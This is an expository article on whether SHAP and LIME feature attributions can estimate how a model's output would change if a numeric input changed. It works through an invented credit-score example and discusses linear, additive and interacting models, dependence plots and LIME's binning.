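# Feature attribution and what-if estimates for numeric inputs

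## What a what-if question about a numeric input asks

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine learning model. An attribution method takes one input, such as a loan application, and gives each of its features (income, savings, years in the job) a number for its part in the prediction. One widely used method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Another method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour around the input.

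People who read feature attributions often want to know how the output would change if an input changed, for example what their score would be if their income were €3,000 higher. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) argue in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* that SHAP can't help with this, because Shapley values apply to binarised features and so don't estimate the effect of changing a numeric feature by a particular amount. A binarised feature is 1 when the original feature has its actual value and 0 when that value is unknown, so it can't represent an income €3,000 higher.

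The dispute dates from that claim, although White and d'Avila Garcez may not have been the first to make it. They made it in passing, in a review of related work, without a proof or an experiment on SHAP. Because they thought SHAP offered no basis for what-if estimates, they left it out when they compared LIME in tests with CLEAR, their own method based on local regressions.

Christoph Molnar makes a similar point in the *Shapley Values* chapter of his online textbook, though for a slightly different reason. He says a Shapley value can't support a claim such as that earning €300 more a year would raise a credit score by 5 points, because it is a single number per feature and doesn't come with a prediction model into which a reader could enter a new income. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, also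 object that Shapley values "do not correspond to specific actions".

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that people commonly use attributions to answer what-if questions. In one of their examples, a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that the corresponding rules had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. It is easy to assume, without noticing, that changing a feature with a small attribution would change little.

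### The model, the attribution and the baseline

The prediction function f is the trained model, treated as a function that maps an input x = (x_1, …, x_p) to an output f(x), such as a score or a probability. The what-if question is the same whether f is a neural network or a collection of decision trees.

Bilodeau and colleagues define a feature attribution method as any function Φ(f, μ, x) that takes a model f, a baseline μ and an example x and, for a model with a single output, returns one number per feature. The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of reference inputs, against which the method compares x. SHAP uses the training data. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of f along the straight line from a reference point to x, usually uses a single point. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, including an input of all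 zeros, the population mean and a blurred copy of an image. The definition is broad enough to include the plain gradient of f at x, which doesn't use μ.

Molnar's chapter has a worked case. A model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. The park nearby contributes €30,000, the area of 50 m² contributes €10,000, the second floor contributes nothing, and the ban on cats contributes minus €50,000. The four numbers add up to minus €10,000, which is the gap between this prediction and the average one. (This adding-up property goes by the name of completeness, or efficiency.)

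Suppose a buyer asks what the model would predict for the same apartment at 55 m². The buyer wants to compare 50 m² with 55 m² while keeping the park, the floor and the cat ban unchanged. The €10,000 comes from comparing 50 m² with the areas in the baseline data, averaged over many combinations of the other features. It answers a different question, and the problem is whether one can derive the buyer's number from it.

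### Forward and inverse questions

By how much does the output move if feature j rises by a set amount δ? This is the forward question, and its answer is the forward marginal effect:

f(x + δe_j) − f(x)

Here e_j is the vector with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, so only feature j changes. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) presents this quantity as an often overlooked alternative to the derivative, the more common definition of a marginal effect. On a graph of f against the feature, the derivative is the slope of the tangent at the current value. The forward effect is measured along the secant, the straight line that joins the curve at x_j to the curve at x_j + δ. The two lines coincide if f is linear, but if f bends, the tangent can be far from the curve by the end of the step. Analysts typically set δ to one unit, though the formula doesn't require it.

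Sometimes a user only needs to know whether the output would change, or in which direction, and not by how much. A loan applicant may only care whether a higher income would raise the score, and an auditor may only care whether a feature that should be irrelevant has any effect. Bilodeau and colleagues use the term "counterfactual model behaviour" for all these cases, meaning the values that f takes as feature j moves within some distance of its actual value. The weaker questions matter when weighing evidence about a method, because a method that cannot tell a rise from a fall cannot give the size of the rise either.

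The inverse question is how large δ must be to change the decision. White and d'Avila Garcez call the smallest such change in one feature, with the other features fixed, a b-perturbation (the b is for "boundary"). In their example, a bank has declined a loan application from Mr Jones, who earns $32,000. If only his salary changed, he would need at least $35,000 to get the loan, so his b-perturbation for salary is $3,000. If more than one feature can change, he might also get the loan with a salary of $33,000 and more than five years in employment.

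Anyone who knows the forward effect for every δ can find the smallest change that reaches any given threshold. Working back from a b-perturbation to the forward effect is harder, because a b-perturbation gives only one point on the curve. White and d'Avila Garcez claimed that Shapley values do not give the effect of a given change and therefore provide no basis for estimating the change that would flip a decision.

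Either question can be about the model or about the world. For the model, one changes the income in the input and recomputes f. If the question is about the world, a higher income might also have raised savings, and the answer has to include such effects (a causal counterfactual).

### A credit score with one bend too many

An invented credit score makes the two questions concrete. It has two inputs, income and savings, both in thousands of euros, and it is a plain sum:

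f(income, savings) = g(income) + savings

The income points g are 0 for incomes up to 20, then rise by 2 for every further €1,000 until they reach 40 at an income of 40, and stay flat above that. The pass mark is 44. The population falls into four income bins of equal size, with incomes spread evenly inside each bin.

| Income bin (€1,000s) | Share of population | Income points g | Average of g in the bin |
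|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | one quarter | 0 throughout | 0 |
| 20–30 | one quarter | from 0 up to 20 | 10 |
| 30–40 | one quarter | from 20 up to 40 | 30 |
| 40–60 | one quarter | 40 throughout | 40 |

The average income is therefore (10 + 25 + 35 + 50)/4 = 30, and the average of g is (0 + 10 + 30 + 40)/4 = 20.

Applicant A has an income of 30 and savings of 18. The income adds 20 points, the total is 38, and A fails by 6 points.

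For the forward question with δ = 5, A's income becomes 35, which gives 30 income points and a score of 48, so the forward marginal effect is 48 − 38 = 10 points. For the inverse question, A needs 6 more points and each €1,000 adds 2, so the smallest rise in income that would let A pass is 3. Only the inverse answer depends on the pass mark. If the bank raised it to 50, A would need a rise of 6 instead of 3, but the effect of a rise of 5 would still be 10 points.

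Applicant B has an income of 50 and applicant C an income of 38. The same rise of 5 adds nothing to B's score, because g is already flat there. It adds 4 points to C's score, 2 for each of the first two thousand and nothing for the other three. The same model and δ therefore give 10, 0 and 4, depending on the applicant's starting income. The inverse question may have no answer. An applicant with savings of 2 cannot reach 44 on any income, because g never exceeds 40. White and d'Avila Garcez allow for this in their definition, noting that changing a feature may never change the class.

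A's numbers also show how little we can learn from a single b-perturbation. Raising A's income by 3 adds 6 points, but raising it by 15, to 45, adds only 20 points rather than the 30 that proportional scaling would give.

This example is simple because g is made of three straight pieces and income and savings do not interact, so a rise in income has the same effect at any level of savings. If a method cannot recover A's 10 points or A's rise of 3 from what it reports about this model, the failure is not due to some unusual feature of neural networks.

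### Why expect an explanation to answer this at all?

A defender of attribution could reply that the method divides up one prediction, and that nobody claimed it would forecast others. White and d'Avila Garcez anticipated a version of this reply. They scored LIME on how well its regressions recovered b-perturbations, and granted that this might seem unfair because Ribeiro and colleagues had not created LIME for that purpose. They argued that the test is appropriate for anyone who accepts a certain account of what an explanation is.

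The philosopher James Woodward (1997) argues that an explanation must show both that the outcome was to be expected under the actual conditions and how it would have changed under different ones. It must therefore answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out three requirements: a true causal generalisation must link the outcome to some variables, the outcome must follow from the actual values of those variables, and the same generalisation must also give the outcome for other values. For example, Coulomb's law gives the electric field around a long straight wire, given the wire's shape and charge. It also gives the field that would exist if someone twisted the wire into a loop.

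Woodward's requirement is meant to exclude irrelevant factors. The colour of the wire does not help explain the field, because changing the colour would not change the field. Similarly, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

White and d'Avila Garcez apply the requirement to machine learning by treating the model's input features as causes and its predictions as effects. This works unusually well as long as the question is about the model, because intervening on an input means editing a number, and the edit affects the output only through f. For applicant A, who has an income of 30 and savings of 18, the generalisation "2 points per €1,000 of income between 20 and 40, plus savings" gives both the actual score of 38 and the score of 48 that A would have at an income of 35.

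The words "between 20 and 40" are part of that explanation. In Woodward's account, a generalisation can explain even if it holds only over a limited range of changes. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring correctly until someone stretches it so far that it breaks. Likewise, a what-if estimate from an attribution could be good over some range of δ and worthless outside it, so the question "can it answer?" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

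White and d'Avila Garcez also judged b-perturbations inadequate on their own, by the same standard. Suppose a model gives Mr Jones a 0.75 probability of defaulting on a loan. They argue that telling him what changes would flip the decision explains something, but leaves out what each feature contributed to the 0.75 and how the features interact (perhaps years of employment count only for salaries below $34,000). They wanted a rule that covers both his actual situation and the nearest situations in which he gets the loan. Their criticism of SHAP therefore doesn't support reporting thresholds alone.

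They also draw support from psychology. Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other, and found that they explain by contrast, saying why one thing happened rather than another. This gives only limited support to the case against attributions because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a set of Shapley values can be read as a contrastive explanation of why the model gave this output rather than the average output. So an attribution can fit Miller's description and still fail Woodward's requirement. Kumar and colleagues question whether the average is a good contrast, since there may be no possible input for which the model gives that output, and it may not be what anyone expected; Applicant A would surely prefer a comparison with the pass mark.

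The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Woodward's requirement always favours the most detailed account, because a more detailed account answers more what-if questions. By that standard, the best available explanation of a neural network would be the complete list of its weights, which hardly anyone could use. A good explanation almost certainly has to do more than answer what-if questions.

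One can still want an answer for A while leaving the philosophy aside. Kumar and colleagues list motives, taken from Selbst and Barocas, for demanding explanations from automated systems. These include respect for the person, the wish to debate whether the model's rules are justified, and the wish to teach people how to get a different result. Someone with the last aim needs to know what f would do with a changed input, whatever the right theory of explanation is. Kumar and colleagues warn that a feature's large influence on an output does not imply that changing the feature will improve the output.

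## Shapley values: features switched between present and absent

White and d'Avila Garcez based their claim about SHAP on its first step, which replaces the numeric input with a list of zeros and ones. The meaning of those zeros and ones determines whether this step rules out estimating how an extra €5,000 would affect applicant A.

### The calculation

For an input with p features, SHAP uses a binary vector z = (z_1, …, z_p), where z_j = 1 if feature j is present and z_j = 0 if it is absent. A set S of present features is called a coalition, a term from game theory, where players join a team one after another.

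Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values drawn from the baseline and averages the outputs. In the version that most software uses, the value of a coalition is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where x_S holds the actual values of the features in S, X_rest holds the values that a random member of the baseline has for all the other features, and E is the average over the baseline. If every feature is present, v is simply f(x). If none is, v is the model's average output.

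Applicant C from the credit example has an income of 38. C's savings are s, and the average savings in the population are m. C gets 36 points for income, and the average is 20.

| Present features | Income used | Savings used | Value v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | drawn from the baseline | drawn from the baseline | 20 + m |
| income | 38 | drawn from the baseline | 36 + m |
| savings | drawn from the baseline | s | 20 + s |
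| both | 38 | s | 36 + s |

Income adds 16 points whether it joins first or second. In most models the order matters, because what one feature adds depends on which others are already present. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all orders:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features.

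*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) describes the Shapley value in words. We pick a random person from the population, replace a random selection of their features with the values from x, and then replace feature j as well. The Shapley value of j is the average change in the output at that last step.

Shapley values satisfy completeness because, in any one order, the steps lead from v(no features) to f(x), so they add up to f(x) minus the average output, and averaging over orders doesn't change the total. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* lists completeness (under the name "local accuracy") as one of three properties that only Shapley values satisfy together, once the method for filling in absent features is fixed. Another is that a feature missing from the original input gets an attribution of zero. The last is consistency,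 which requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution must not fall. Consistency therefore compares two models on the same input. None of the three properties describes what happens in a what-if question, where x_j changes and the model stays the same.

### KernelSHAP: a regression on switches

The number of coalitions doubles with each feature, and with 20 features there are more than a million. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates all the Shapley values together with a regression. It samples coalitions, computes v for each one, and fits the linear function

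φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_p z_p

to those values by weighted least squares. A coalition S has the weight

(p − 1) / [ C(p, |S|) · |S| · (p − |S|) ]

where C(p, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three gets 1/4 and a coalition of two gets 1/8. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight forces the fitted function to match the average output and f(x) exactly. If the regression covers all the coalitions, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

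A regression coefficient on income is usually a rate, such as points per €1,000. KernelSHAP's coefficient is in points per flip of the switch z_income from 0 to 1. C's 16 points are the difference in output between an income drawn from the population and an income of 38. Neither setting of the switch represents an income of 43. White and d'Avila Garcez described this part of the method correctly.

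### Two meanings of "absent"

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines SHAP slightly differently from above. It sets v(S) to the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over the members of the baseline that share x's values on the features in S. This is conditional absence. Because it is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee assumed that the features are independent and drew the missing values from the whole baseline, which is interventional absence. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent.

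Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional absence, used as an approximation to conditional absence, is actually the correct definition. In their example, the model f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 ignores x_2, and the two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. For the input (1, 1), under conditional absence, learning that x_2 = 1 reveals that x_1 = 1. Adding x_2 first therefore raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, while adding it after x_1 changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives x_2 a Shapley value of 1/4. Under interventional absence its value is 0, which matches the effect of any change to x_2 on the model's output.

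In their general argument, they distinguish a property of a person from the number entered into the algorithm. One can change that number without changing the others, even if the properties are closely related in the world. Interventional absence describes the average result of setting some inputs this way, and computing it requires knowing only that the inputs determine the output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both versions, for different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. This could help someone who suspects that a model relies on a sensitive feature through its proxies.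 In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values.

So conditional values are suited to asking which features carry information about an outcome, and interventional values to asking what the model does with its inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional absence requires an additional model of how the features depend on each other, while interventional absence can give f combinations that never occur, such as the age of a student with the work history of a pensioner. A forward marginal effect can also involve an unlikely input, but only the one the user asked about. Because A wants to know what the model would do, the SHAP values from here on are interventional.

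### Why a single value has no rate of change

The credit score adds income points and savings, so an applicant's attribution for income is their income points minus the average of 20.

| Applicant | Income | SHAP value of income | Effect of a rise of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 50 | +20 | 0 |
| C | 38 | +16 | +4 |

The ranking by attribution is the reverse of the ranking by effect. If A and B relied on their SHAP values for advice, A would conclude that income doesn't matter at all, and B would conclude that it matters a great deal.

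A's attribution is 0 because gains and losses cancel out over this population. Giving people A's income raises the scores of most who earn less than A and lowers the scores of most who earn more. A would also get 0 from a model that gave everyone 20 income points regardless of income, and under that model a rise of 5 would add nothing. So the same attribution can occur whether the effect of that rise is 10 or 0.

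*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a feature's contribution as the difference between the prediction after setting the feature to its value and the prediction when its value isn't known. But a pay rise changes A's income from one known value to another.

A tempting repair is to divide the attribution by the feature's distance from its average. C earns 8 more than the average of 30, and 16/8 gives 2 points per €1,000. That happens to be the true slope at C's income, and it gives the right answer for rises of up to 2. For a rise of 10 it predicts 20 points, but the true effect is 4, because g is flat above 40. For B the ratio is 20/20, or 1 point per €1,000, when the true effect of any rise is nothing. For A it is 0/0. (The same ratio appears in Deep SHAP, a variant for neural networks, but there it serves to pass attributions back through the layers.)

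The sign of an attribution also doesn't reliably show whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study people who change their inputs in response to an explanation, such as drivers who want a lower insurance premium. In one of their examples, the model is g(x) = x_1 − x_2², the two features are independent, and the person has x_1 = 16 and x_2 = 4. The Shapley value of x_2 is the average of X_2² minus 16. If x_2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, that average is 13 and the attribution is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. In both cases, the slope at x_2 = 4 is −8, and raising x_2 by 1 lowers the output by 9.

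Reducing x_2 from 4 to 3 raises the premium by 7, so a driver who takes +12 to mean that x_2 is pushing the premium up, and reduces it in response, would pay more. The driver and the model are the same in both populations, so a person who knows only the attribution can't tell whether to raise or lower x_2.

### Where attributions do give the effect

White and d'Avila Garcez stated their claim without qualification, but there are exceptions, and two of them are of some practical use.

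**Linear models.** Let f(x) = b + β_1 x_1 + … + β_p x_p, and let μ_j be the baseline average of feature j. When feature j joins a coalition, x_j takes the place of values that average μ_j, and every other term stays the same. The change is β_j(x_j − μ_j) in every order, so

φ_j = β_j(x_j − μ_j)

Dividing by (x_j − μ_j) therefore gives the coefficient β_j, and multiplying β_j by δ gives the forward marginal effect. This calculation is exact here, although it failed for C. The user must know the average and know that the model is linear, and x_j must differ from the average. Absence must also be interventional, because Chen and colleagues show that conditional absence splits the credit between correlated features, so the division no longer gives β_j.

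Chen and colleagues also ran a kind of what-if test of SHAP. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether an applicant would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, and replaced up to ten features, one after another in ranked order, with their population means. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

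This is good evidence for preferring interventional values, but weak evidence that attributions answer what-if questions in general. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so setting feature j to its mean changes the log odds by exactly −φ_j. The test used only this change, so the attribution gave the answer directly. An applicant who asks about €3,000 more income would still have to divide the income attribution by the difference between their income and the mean, then multiply by €3,000.

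**Additive models.** Now let each feature have a curve of its own, so that f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p). The same argument about joining a coalition gives

φ_j(x) = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

If we compute this at the shifted input as well and subtract, the average drops out:

φ_j(x + δe_j) − φ_j(x) = f_j(x_j + δ) − f_j(x_j)

The right-hand side is the forward marginal effect, whatever shape the curves have. For A, the attribution of income rises from 0 at an income of 30 to 10 at an income of 35. For C, it rises from 16 to 20. The differences, 10 points and 4 points, are both correct.

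In an additive model, φ_j depends only on feature j, so the second attribution can come from another person's explanation. From B's 20 and C's 16, A can tell that an income of 50 would add 20 points and an income of 38 would add 16, without anyone running the model on A's changed application. A cannot estimate the effect of a change from a single SHAP value, but can trace the whole what-if curve from a collection of them if they come from an additive model and share a baseline.

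**Models with interactions.** Let f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, and let the baseline be the single point (0, 0). At the input (2, 3) the output is 6. With only one feature present, the product is 0, so whichever feature is added second contributes the full 6. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 3. At (3, 3) the output is 9 and each feature gets 4.5.

Raising x_1 from 2 to 3 therefore changes the output by 3 but changes φ_1 by only 1.5. The other 1.5 turns up in φ_2, although x_2 hasn't moved. With a product of three features, the attribution of the feature that moved would show only a third of the effect. The full effect appears only in the change of the sum of all the attributions, and by completeness this is true for every model, because the average output cancels:

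Σ_k φ_k(x + δe_j) − Σ_k φ_k(x) = f(x + δe_j) − f(x)

This is a circular way to find the effect. Computing SHAP attributions at the shifted input requires the value of the full coalition there, which is f(x + δe_j). Subtracting f(x) from that value gives the effect without the attributions.

**The shifted input as the baseline.** SHAP can also use a single chosen point as its baseline. Suppose we explain A's actual application with the application at an income of 35 as the baseline. The two inputs differ only in income, so savings get 0 and income gets

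φ_income = f(30, 18) − f(35, 18) = 38 − 48 = −10

This is the forward marginal effect with its sign reversed, because an attribution measures the change from the baseline to the input. It holds for any model, with or without interactions, and some methods that combine attributions with counterfactual explanations build on it. But the calculation again starts from the number the user wanted, because the value of the empty coalition is now f(35, 18).

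The 2019 claim is therefore too broad, because it's wrong about linear models and about sets of attributions from additive models. It does hold for a single attribution from a model of unknown form, which is how most people encounter SHAP, and the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues extend that point to a much larger class of methods. The attributions alone aren't enough to tell which kind of model produced them.

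### Reading a dependence plot as a what-if curve

Many users do have a whole set of SHAP values. The SHAP software draws dependence plots, in which each dot is a person, the horizontal axis is the value of one feature and the vertical axis is that feature's SHAP value. For the credit score, a dependence plot of income would show the curve g shifted down by 20, and A could read the effect of any rise in income from it.

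In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask when such a reading is valid. In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. On the dependence plot, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and a 53-year-old patient has a value of zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the first patient if they were 53.

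That may be false. In one of their plots, the SHAP values for age rise with age across a patient and the 50 most similar patients, but raising that patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the model's prediction. The plot shows only one term of the sum that makes up the prediction. The patient's SHAP value for chest pain during exercise also changes with age if the model treats such pain as more or less serious depending on age, just as changing x_1 changes φ_2 for the product x_1 x_2. In another of their plots, patients of nearly the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs, so the values don't form a single curve.

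If the model is additive, the dots lie on a single line with the same shape as the what-if curve. Günther and colleagues relax this condition so that it need hold only approximately and only in a region around the patient. They call the SHAP value of feature j nearly invariant to changes in the other features if, among people in the region with the same x_j, its variance is on average at most some small ε. On a dependence plot, the dots then stay close to a line. Their theorem requires this for the SHAP values of all d features, so a tidy plot for age alone isn't enough. If the condition holds, an additive model can approximate f in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

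Even the full condition doesn't guarantee a correct what-if estimate, because the error is averaged over real people in the region, while a what-if question changes one feature and holds the rest fixed. Suppose f = x_1 x_2 again, but in a population where x_1 and x_2 are always equal. The Shapley formula then gives x_1 an attribution of t²/2 minus a constant for a person with both features at t. The dots lie on a curve, ε is zero, and an additive model reproduces f for everyone in the population. If a person has both features at 2 and only x_1 rises to 10, the dependence plot suggests an increase of 48, but the output rises by 16, from 4 to 20. The estimate is wrong because the additive model matches f only when the two features are equal, and the change makes them unequal.

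The explanation card has a safeguard against this. The card is a sheet that a model's provider would hand over with the SHAP values, explaining which readings of them are valid. For every person in the region, the provider varies the age, records how the prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines on the dependence plot. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to estimate how a different age would change the prediction. If they are far apart, the plot doesn't reflect the model's behaviour.

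This works, but the dotted lines come from running the model on changed inputs. They are forward marginal effects collected over a neighbourhood, and a doctor could read the answer from them without the SHAP values. The card mainly adds a warning for people who would otherwise have looked only at the dots.

### Drawing the baseline from nearby

An earlier proposal tried to make the SHAP values themselves more local. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues start from a model whose output is 2x_2² if x_1 is above zero and −x_2² otherwise. With x_2 = 2, the output is 8 if x_1 is above zero and −4 otherwise. If both features follow a standard normal distribution in the population, the SHAP value of x_1 is then 3.75 for every positive x_1. A person at x_1 = 0.01 therefore gets the same attribution as a person at x_1 = 2, although decreasing x_1 by 0.02 would lower the first person's output by 12 and leave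 the second person's unchanged.

Their remedy, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives members of the baseline more weight the closer they are to x. A bandwidth σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP, while a smaller one gives x_1 a larger attribution near the threshold than far from it, as it should. The attributions now add up to f(x) minus the weighted average output in the neighbourhood. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which takes little extra computation because changing σ only reweights outputs that the method has already computed.

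But they still compare x with an average, only a more local one. As σ shrinks towards zero, every attribution goes to zero, because the method ends up comparing x with itself. Incomes in the invented population are symmetric around 30, and g falls on one side of 30 by as much as it rises on the other. If income and savings are independent, applicant A's richer and poorer neighbours therefore cancel out, just as the whole population did before, and A's income gets an attribution of 0 at every bandwidth. B's attribution also shrinks to 0 in a narrow neighbourhood, where g is flat. For a what-if question, 0 is the right answer for B but the wrong one for A, whose income is on the steepest part of the curve.

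The alternative is to fit a straight line to the model's outputs near x. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues argue against this in their supplement because the user has to choose the form of the local model and the fit can mislead. In their threshold example, when x_1 is between −0.4 and 0, a larger x_2 lowers the output on the person's side of the threshold. The fitted line still gives x_2 a positive effect, because the neighbourhood extends across the threshold to where the output rises with x_2. However, a line fitted to the original features has coefficients in points per €1,000, so even if they are wrong, they are estimates of the quantity that A asked for.

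## LIME: numbers replaced by bins

LIME also fits a linear model, but by default it first replaces each income with a 1 if it lies in the same range as the applicant's own income, and a 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient for income is therefore the difference in points between being inside and outside that range, not the number of points per €1,000. Default LIME thus also uses the zeros and ones that White and d'Avila Garcez objected to in SHAP, although the values mean something different in LIME.

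### From an income to a zero or a one

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes LIME's default procedure for tables of numeric data and proves what its output converges to as the number of samples grows. To explain f at an input x, LIME does the following.

1. It cuts the range of each feature into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each.
2. It makes up new samples. For each feature it picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
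3. It codes every sample as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature whose value lies in the same bin as x's value.
4. It runs f on the sample's actual numbers and gives the sample a weight of exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of features that lie in a different bin from x's and ν is a setting called the bandwidth.
5. It fits a linear function of the zeros and ones to the outputs by weighted least squares. This function is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.

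LIME's documentation gives the same defaults, with binning on, quartile bins and 5,000 samples. LIME fits a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that the penalty makes almost no difference with that many samples. Users can choose deciles or entropy-based bins instead, or turn binning off. According to a note on LIME's *Releases* page, the cut-off normal distribution in step 2 replaced an earlier way of drawing values.

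The weights in step 4 are meant to make the explanation local, but they depend on how many bins match, not on the distances between values. For applicant C, who earns 38, a sample with an income of 41 is as far away as one with an income of 5. The weights also fall off slowly. The documentation gives the default bandwidth as 0.75√d for d features, so a sample that matches none of x's bins still has exp(−0.89), or 41%, of the weight of a sample that matches all of them. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75d), which makes it 51%.) Sokol and Flach remark in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) that binning before sampling produces a neighbourhood that is more global than local, with only the weights to counteract this.

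### Applicant C's explanation

The four income bins of the invented credit score are quartiles, so LIME would use exactly those. The income points g average 0, 10, 30 and 40 in them, and C is in the third. If all samples have equal weight, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a coefficient reduces to the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it. LIME samples savings independently of income, so savings drop out of the difference, and C's coefficient for income is

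30 − (0 + 10 + 40)/3 = 30 − 16.7 = +13.3

The coefficient is 13.3 at any bandwidth, even without the assumption of equal weights, because the weights cancel in an additive model.

A user who reads the surrogate as a small model of f can put a new income into it:

| C's income changes from 38 to | Surrogate's prediction | True change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | +2 |
| 41 | −13.3 | +4 |
| 15 | −13.3 | −36 |

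The surrogate's only input for income is whether it falls in C's bin. Because C's coefficient is positive, the surrogate predicts a loss whenever income leaves the bin, even through a pay rise. Its prediction for an income of 41 has the wrong sign, even though g never falls as income rises.

LIME gives everyone in C's bin the same income coefficient, +13.3, even though a rise of 5 would add 10 points for an applicant who earns 31 and only 2 for one who earns 39. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a model trained on wine data, where the explanations for two inputs in the same bins were indistinguishable after allowing for sampling noise. They also point out that LIME lacks completeness, because the surrogate can't match f at every input in a bin. For C, it counts 30 income points, the bin's average, instead of the actual 36.

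The opposite problem appears at the edge of a bin. Applicant A earns exactly 30, which is the boundary between two bins. If A counts as part of the bin below, the coefficient is 10 − 23.3 = −13.3, and the surrogate predicts a gain of 13.3 for a rise of 5. If A counts as part of the bin above, the coefficient is +13.3, and the surrogate predicts no change for the same rise. The true gain is 10.

### Different models with the same explanation

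More samples wouldn't help C, and Garreau and von Luxburg's main theorem shows why. For a bounded model, an input within the range of the bins, and no penalty in the regression, the coefficient of feature j settles at

β_j = a · E[π z_j f(X)] − b · E[π f(X)]

Here X is a random sample, π is its weight, and z_j is its 0 or 1 for feature j. The constants a and b depend only on the bandwidth and the numbers of bins and features. The model f appears only in the two averages. A cell is one combination of bins, such as income between 30 and 40 and savings in the lowest quarter. All samples in a cell have the same π and z_j, because these depend only on which bins the sample falls into. Each average is therefore a weighted sum of f's average outputs in the cells.

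Two models with the same average output in every cell therefore get the same explanation in the large-sample limit, however their outputs vary within the cells. For the credit score, the income points only need to have the same average in each income bin. Suppose three banks use the same rule for incomes outside C's bin. Within the bin, the first bank's points rise from 20 to 40 as income increases, the second bank gives everyone 30, and the third bank's points fall from 40 to 20.

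| Income points between 30 and 40 | LIME coefficient for C | True effect of 38 → 39 | True effect of 38 → 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rise from 20 to 40 | +13.3 | +2 | +4 |
| 30 throughout | +13.3 | 0 | +10 |
| fall from 40 to 20 | +13.3 | −2 | +16 |

So the coefficient doesn't determine even the direction of a small change. A larger sample only brings the three banks' explanations closer together. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, observes that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME's output and the gradient of f.

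Linear models are a partial exception, as they were for SHAP. If f is linear with slope λ in feature j, the coefficient is λ times the gap between the feature's average in x's bin and its average in the other bins, so a user who knows those averages can divide the coefficient by the gap to get λ. For C the gap is 35 − 28.3 = 6.7, and 13.3/6.7 is 2 points per €1,000, which happens to be the true slope at C's income. But the credit score isn't linear, and for applicant B, who earns 50, the same division gives a slope of 1 when the true slope is 0, as it did with B's SHAP value.

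The gap between the average in the input's bin and the average of the other bins can also be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one input of a linear model with ten features, first with four bins per feature and then with five. The training data were spread evenly between −10 and 10. With five bins, the input lay in the central bin of every feature, so the gap was zero and all ten coefficients came out close to zero. With four bins, they didn't, even though the model and input were the same.

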